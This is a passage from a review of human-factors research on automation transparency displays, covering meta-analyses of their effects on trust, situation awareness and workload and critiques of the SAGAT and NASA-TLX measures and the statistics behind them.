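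Of the 46 experiments in Rajabiyazdi's review, 38 measured trust, 30 measured task performance and 24 measured workload. Only 12, about a quarter, measured situation awareness, compared with just over half in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues. Much of the gap probably comes from the inclusion rules, since Rajabiyazdi included experiments that measured only trust.

One analysis in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled ten studies of task performance. Rajabiyazdi reports that the result doesn't support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average in comparable studies. It doesn't show that transparency has no effect either, because ten studies with varied results can leave a wide range of possible average effects, including useful improvements.

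The analysis was also unfinished. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias, or pooled the results for trust, workload or awareness. Many papers didn't report their data in a form she could use. Eight of the ten studies required intermediate skill from participants, one required less and one required more. The analysis therefore provides little evidence on whether displays help professionals more or less than beginners.

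Rajabiyazdi concludes there is little evidence that designers can apply transparency as a general principle. According to the abstract of the talk, published by TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction research group, different versions of transparency have led to contradictory results even in similar contexts. This fits the convoy, IMPACT and nuclear experiments, where the results depended heavily on what the display added and where it appeared.

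Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 pooled analysis of six Recommender experiments favoured the fuller display. This doesn't contradict Rajabiyazdi's result, which is an average across displays with much less in common. The six experiments tested similar displays on nearly the same task, so their average applies to a graph that shows the agent's calculations to someone choosing between two vehicles. A designer who copies that graph for a similar task has good reason to expect people to use the agent's advice more accurately, but there is much less basis for predicting the effect of a display known only to be "more transparent".

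### Why they disagree about workload and uncertainty

Only two of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found higher workload. In the robot mule study, people's gaze rested longer on the fuller displays, although their ratings didn't change. In the other, participants supervised a robot as it followed a track, and more text raised their NASA-TLX workload ratings, mainly on the physical demand scale. The experimenters suggested that participants had counted the extra reading as physical effort.

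Neither result clearly shows overload, and another study found no difference in how long people's gaze rested on the display. But the track-following study fits the idea that sentences take more effort to read than compact icons.

The reductions in workload came from less typical displays. In the nuclear component experiments, crews received spoken messages as well as added graphics. In the drone studies, the aircraft reported what it could still do after a problem, for example that it could follow its flight path but needed someone to control its altitude and speed. In a third case, an automated wingman communicated its intention to support the pilot and correct the pilot's errors.

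The review counted all of these as transparency, since it didn't tie its definition to any one model. A review limited to the SAT model would probably have left most of them out and found fewer reductions in workload. The wingman's message might also have lowered workload simply because the pilot knew that help was available, not because the pilot understood better how the wingman works.

The effect of displaying uncertainty is hard to judge from Bhaskara's review because it groups different additions under the same label. The review sorts displays into low, medium, high and very high transparency. "High" means adding uncertainty in the first IMPACT experiment, predictions in the robot mule experiment, and a time of report in the convoy experiment. The review finds that these displays had inconsistent effects on trust and usability, but there was little reason to expect such different additions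 to have the same effect.

The later reviews don't isolate the effect of showing uncertainty either. In all 17 studies reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, the displays went from less to more information, and many added uncertainty only on top of reasons or predictions. Rajabiyazdi's comparisons control how many types of information a display adds, but not which types, so a reason and an uncertainty marking each count as one addition.

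### Endsley on transparency and explanation

Endsley, whose theory the SAT model builds on, argued more broadly in *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) that people need awareness of AI systems to oversee them, and that people and AI will also need shared awareness as these systems become better teammates. The paper sets out what information a team has to share and discusses displays and processes that could support this.

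Her webinar, *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, separates transparency from explanation. Transparency covers what the system is doing now and what it will do next, so it supports situation awareness. Explanation mainly covers what the system has already done, and it helps people build a mental model, a lasting understanding of how the system works. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) likewise ties transparency to understanding an AI system's actions in real time.

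With the robot mule, an icon showing that the robot is turning to save fuel would be transparency, which helps the operator during this detour. A debriefing on how the robot generally trades off fuel and time would be explanation, which may help the operator anticipate the next detour. The distinction matters more with AI that keeps learning, because retraining can make an operator's accurate mental model out of date. The operator would then depend more on the live display.

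The reviewed experiments give some support to the first half of this argument. The robot mule's predictions improved awareness, as did showing an aircraft's past, present or projected flight path in the drone studies. Both results suggest that information about what comes next is useful during the task.

Much less evidence supports the claim about explanation and mental models. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that none of the five studies had tested whether transparency improved operators' mental models, and the review of 17 studies didn't include mental models among its outcomes. The closest evidence comes from the ship collision-avoidance experiment by Pharmer and others, in which people performed better after receiving instructions on what the decision aid took into account. That experiment didn't compare the instructions with a live display of the same facts.

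The SAT model also doesn't fit Endsley's distinction between transparency and explanation. Its Level 2 gives the agent's reasons, as an explanation would, but the displays presented those reasons while the operator could still act on them. RoboLeader's message about fog was useful because it arrived before the participant accepted the detour. The timing of a reason may matter more for awareness than whether a designer calls it transparency or explanation.

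Endsley's point about shared awareness is the largest extrapolation from the data. In most of the reviewed experiments, information went only from the agent to the person, so the agent had no information about what the person had noticed or was about to do. The helicopter agent that adapted to its crew's workload came closer to shared awareness, but the probes in that study tested what the crew knew, not whether the crew and the agent had the same understanding of the situation.

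## Whether the awareness and workload measures support the conclusions

Researchers usually conclude that a fuller display improved awareness if people answered more probes correctly with it, and they often conclude that it added no workload if workload ratings didn't differ significantly. The case for transparency displays relies on both inferences, but either can be wrong, even in a careful experiment with correct statistics.

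### When the answers are on the display

Suppose people in an experiment answer 12 questions with four options each, using a display that either shows or omits the agent's predictions. Eight questions are about the world, such as where the nearest threat is, and people answer 75 per cent of them correctly with either display. The other four are about the agent's predictions, such as the robot's predicted arrival time. People answer 75 per cent of these correctly when the display shows the predictions and 25 per cent when it doesn't, which they could do by guessing.

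| Questions | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| World (8) | 6 correct (75%) | 6 correct (75%) |
| Agent's predictions (4) | 1 correct (25%) | 3 correct (75%) |
| Total (12) | 7 correct (58%) | 9 correct (75%) |

The total rises by 17 points, although people know no more about the world. The size of the rise also depends on the mix of questions. If four questions were about the world and eight about the predictions, the same people with the same knowledge would gain 33 points, going from 42 to 75 per cent.

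A total can rise even when people answer fewer questions about the world correctly. If the predictions distracted people so that they answered only five of the eight world questions correctly, the total would still rise from 7 to 8. The improvement would disappear only if their accuracy on the world questions fell to 50 per cent.

Some experiments measure participants' awareness of the machines only. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) measured awareness at five points in a trial with three questions about each unmanned ground vehicle, one each for perception, comprehension and projection.

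Awareness of the agent is still a legitimate goal. A supervisor who doesn't know that the robot is about to turn is missing something important, and the SAT model's designers wanted displays to provide that kind of information. A display can improve awareness by putting the answer on the screen, as a fuel gauge does. With a freeze probe, people must also have read and remembered the information. The rise from one correct answer to three is therefore a real gain in awareness of the agent, but researchers shouldn't describe it as better awareness of the whole situation.

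Knowing what the agent predicts is also different from knowing what will happen. "When does the robot expect to arrive?" tests whether the operator has read the display, while "When will the robot arrive?" tests whether the operator can project future events. The answers differ only when the robot is wrong. If its prediction doesn't account for a closed bridge, an operator who repeats that prediction gets the first question right and the second wrong. An experiment in which every prediction comes true can't distinguish the two kinds of knowledge.

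The fairest questions are ones that people could answer with either display. For example, a basic display that shows fuel and distance lets an operator estimate whether the robot will run out of fuel before the rally point. If people answered that question better when they could also see the robot's prediction, the prediction would have helped them with something they could have worked out themselves. Researchers should report these scores separately from scores on questions that only one group had the information to answer.

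### How well do SAGAT and SPAM work?

The main evidence supporting the probes is Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brings its results together with those of other systematic reviews. SAGAT, which freezes the task to question people, detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies. This rose to 94 per cent among the 64 studies that used it as intended, with enough participants and separate scores for each question or level. SPAM, which questions people while they work, detected an expected difference in 64 per cent of studies.

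The meta-analysis also found that SAGAT's questions disrupted the task less than SPAM's. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload, while none of 11 found such harm from SAGAT. The evidence also did not support the common worry that freeze probes mainly test working memory.

SPAM scores are also correlated with workload, and people can put off a question until they are less busy. A transparency display that makes the task easier could therefore speed up their answers without improving what they know.

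These figures overstate the evidence for SAGAT. A measure counts as sensitive here if it finds a difference that the researchers expected, but nobody knows independently whether awareness differed in each study. The invented experiment above would count as a success for SAGAT if the researchers had expected the total to rise. If a display didn't affect awareness, a good measure would find no difference and be counted as insensitive.

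Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) make the strongest criticism in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. They note that Endsley's scoring gave a study full credit for one significant result, no matter how many of its other results were not significant. They also object that her analysis of intrusiveness treated non-significant results as evidence of no effect. Eleven small studies could all miss a modest disruption. Some of the other reviews that Moens and colleagues examined also described SAGAT's freezes as intrusive.

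There is little evidence on SAGAT's reliability. One study of nursing students reported Cronbach's alpha values from 0.37 to 0.72. Alpha is higher when people who do well on some questions also do well on the others, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. A low value may only mean that the questions test separate pieces of knowledge, since someone can know the robot's route and not its fuel level. But if it reflects random error in the scores, real improvements will be harder to detect in small experiments.

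Moens and colleagues still recommend SAGAT as best practice, which seems right given the alternatives. Self-ratings of awareness mostly don't agree with probe scores, and people who score higher on SART also tend to report higher workload on NASA-TLX.

### Does better awareness mean better performance?

If probe scores predict performance, that is some evidence that they measure something useful. In Endsley's meta-analysis, objective awareness measures predicted performance in 89 per cent of studies, with an average correlation of 0.46. With that correlation, awareness scores would account for about 21 per cent of the variance in performance.

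Bakdash and colleagues re-examined 38 of the papers, which typically had 24 participants and three correlations each. They calculated that if the true correlation were 0.29, a single test with 24 participants would have a 41 per cent chance of detecting it. With three tests, the chance of at least one significant result is 79 per cent. One would therefore expect a high share of studies to find a significant result even if the relationship were fairly modest.

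Endsley also averaged only the significant and nearly significant correlations, which raises the average because small studies reach significance only when the correlation is large. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations reported in detail, the average fell to 0.29. Even 0.29 may be too high, because it leaves out another 139 results that researchers tested but did not report in detail.

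A meta-analysis by Bakdash et al. (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and task performance. The plausible range for individual results was −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association between the two.

*Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends Endsley's approach by arguing that different aspects of awareness should affect different aspects of performance. This is fair, since knowing the robot's fuel level shouldn't help anyone spot a sniper, and including such pairs lowers the average correlation. But researchers have to decide which pairs are relevant before they see the results, and Endsley's analysis in effect chose them by statistical significance. The correlation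 for well-matched pairs may be higher than 0.26, but her method can't show how much higher.

Even a real gain in awareness may make little difference to performance. If a display raised awareness by half a standard deviation, and the correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance were entirely causal, performance would improve by about 0.13 standard deviations. An experiment would need hundreds of participants to detect an improvement that small. The benefit could be quite different in a particular job, so researchers need to measure decisions as well as awareness.

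### What a non-significant workload difference can hide

The smallest effect that an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is roughly:

d = 2.8 / √n, when n people each use both displays

d = 2.8 × √(2/n), when each display has its own group of n people

The smallest detectable d is about 0.5 when 30 people use both displays, and about 0.9 with two groups of 20, as in comparisons between two displays in the convoy experiments. The first d is in standard deviations of the differences between each person's two ratings, and the second is in standard deviations of ratings across people. If both standard deviations were 15 points on NASA-TLX, the smallest detectable changes would be about 8 and 13 points, so either experiment would usually miss a 5-point rise.

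Suppose 30 people rate their workload with both displays, and the fuller one averages 2 points higher. If the standard deviation of their differences is 15, the standard error is 15/√30, or 2.74. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 2 ± 2.05 × 2.74, which runs from −3.6 to 7.6. The data are therefore compatible with a drop of 3 points, no change, or a rise of 7. The researchers might still report that the fuller display did not increase workload, because the difference is not significant (p = .47).

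Researchers use equivalence testing to check whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. Before the experiment, they choose the largest change they would consider negligible, say 5 points in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one of whether the true change is above −5 points and one of whether it is below 5. Both tests are significant at the usual 5 per cent level if the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5.

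In the example, that interval runs from −2.7 to 6.7, so the experiment can't establish equivalence. It found neither a significant increase in workload nor good evidence that workload stayed about the same. With 100 people and the same average difference and spread, the interval would run from −0.5 to 4.5, and the researchers could rule out a change of 5 points or more. To rule out only an increase of that size, they would need just the test of the upper limit, which the 30-person experiment would still fail.

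Even if the display truly made no difference, about 80 people would have to use both displays for an 80 per cent chance of passing the equivalence test. If it added 2 points, about 155 would have to. Recruiting that many professionals is hard. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, for example, tested 34 ship navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*. A less variable rating or several ratings from each person would reduce the number needed. Researchers can report a confidence interval even when they can't recruit enough people to show equivalence.

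Researchers also have to justify the limit of 5 points, because otherwise they could choose one so wide that almost any display would pass. They could, for example, measure how much workload ratings rise before operators start missing alarms, and set the limit below that.

### What does a NASA-TLX score mean?

NASA-TLX is used widely enough that researchers can compare its scores across many studies, though wide use doesn't show that the scores measure what researchers take them to measure. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10 per cent of the 2024 papers at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, used it, and four decades of independent evaluations have supported its reliability and sensitivity. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* describes how it spread while many other workload questionnaires were short-lived.

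In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) challenge the index by analyzing its level of measurement, which determines what arithmetic is valid for its scores. If a person's ratings show only that one task was more demanding than another, and not by how much, averaging them can mislead.

For example, suppose one operator's rating rises from 20 to 40 with a fuller display, while another's falls from 60 to 50. The average rises from 40 to 45. If the scale were relabeled so that 40 became 25 and 50 became 30, with 20 and 60 unchanged, the ratings would keep the same order, but the average would fall from 40 to 27.5. If only the order means anything, there is no fact about whether average workload rose or fell.

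This example is extreme, and averages are more reliable when most people's ratings move in the same direction. The criticism matters more for the small differences typical of transparency experiments, where some people's ratings rise and others' fall.

NASA-TLX also has no standard scale design, as Taylor notes in *Tipping the Scales*, a University of Virginia thesis on how rounding, reversal and scale design affect the results. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) compared levels of transparency using a version with only four points. If those four points covered a scale from 0 to 100, each step would be 33 points, and many people whose workload rose by 10 points would give the same answer as before. An unchanged score on a coarse scale is therefore weaker evidence that a display adds no work. Reversing a scale can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion, as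 it may have done in the experiment with Army aviators.

The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) gives the questionnaire 38 per cent on a checklist of good practice in developing scales. The questionnaire meets the criteria for defining workload and explaining where its items came from, but not the one for having at least ten people per item in the initial test. The low score is a reason to seek better evidence about the scale, but it doesn't show that the ratings are inaccurate.

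Some of the six ratings may also be irrelevant to a particular job. *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026) examined whether researchers could drop some of them for pilots in a simulator without making the measure less valid. Dropping a rating that a display barely affects, such as physical demand, would make a rise in mental demand easier to see in the average.

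People may also rate the main task rather than the display. Someone who spends half an hour looking for threats and occasionally glances at a robot display will probably base the rating on the search.

*Controversy in human factors constructs* argues that measures such as workload are mainly tools for prediction, rather than readings of something that exists independently of them. On that view, researchers should ask what a higher NASA-TLX score predicts. A 5-point rise is worth avoiding if it goes with missed threats, but may not matter if it predicts nothing.

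### When workload measures disagree

In several of the experiments, decisions slowed or gaze patterns changed while workload ratings stayed the same. These results can be consistent, since a person can work harder for a moment and forget it by the end of the mission.

Eye measures are the hardest to interpret because researchers use them as evidence of both awareness and workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues count longer fixations on a fuller display as an increase in workload. But Moens and colleagues report that how often and how long people look at something can be associated with better awareness. Four of ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation.

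Heart rate is similarly hard to interpret. Two of three studies found higher heart rates with displays associated with better awareness, but heart rate is also associated with workload. Researchers could therefore interpret the same increase as engagement or strain, depending on whether they hoped or doubted that the display would work.

Operators' performance on their other tasks can help decide between these interpretations. If people look at the predictions for longer, answer more questions about the robot and spot just as many threats, the extra looking was probably worthwhile. If they spot fewer threats, the extra looking interfered with that task, whatever their ratings show.

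Researchers should choose their main workload measure in advance. With five independent measures, each tested at the 5 per cent level, a display that has no effect on workload would have a 23 per cent chance of appearing to raise it on at least one. But if researchers conclude that workload rose only when all five measures show an increase, they will miss many real increases.

### More information or different information?

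In all 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, the displays added information cumulatively, so a change in awareness or workload could come from either the new type of information or the greater amount of information on the screen.

The order matters as well. In this invented experiment, reasons and predictions partly duplicate each other:

| Display | Probe score |
|---|---|
| Basic | 60% |
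| Basic and reasons | 70% |
| Basic and predictions | 75% |
| Basic, reasons and predictions | 76% |

If a cumulative experiment added the reasons first, scores would rise from 60 to 70 per cent, then to 76 per cent with the predictions, so reasons would seem to help more than predictions. If it added the predictions first, scores would rise from 60 to 75 per cent, then to 76 per cent with the reasons, and reasons would seem almost useless. Both sets of results would be correct, but you couldn't tell from either one that reasons and predictions each provide most of the benefit on their own.

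Workload results can have the same problem, and sometimes the task changes too. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), people watched scenarios in which drones acted on their own and explained their actions. Median workload was 66 and 72.5 in the two simpler scenarios, and 86 and 84.5 in the two with multiple events. The busier scenarios had more explanations but also more drone actions to follow, and the extra actions might have raised workload as much or more without any explanations.

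To separate the effect of the type of information from the effect of its amount, an experiment could show everyone the same number of icons and change only what they mean. One group might see six icons for the robot's current status, while another sees three for status and three for its predictions. Because the second group would see less status information, this design tests which information to include, a choice designers often face on small screens, rather than whether to add more.

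Separating the effect of reasons from that of predictions is easier. It requires only a display that shows predictions without reasons, which the IMPACT experiments lacked. In the invented experiment, adding that display would show that predictions alone do nearly as well as predictions and reasons together.
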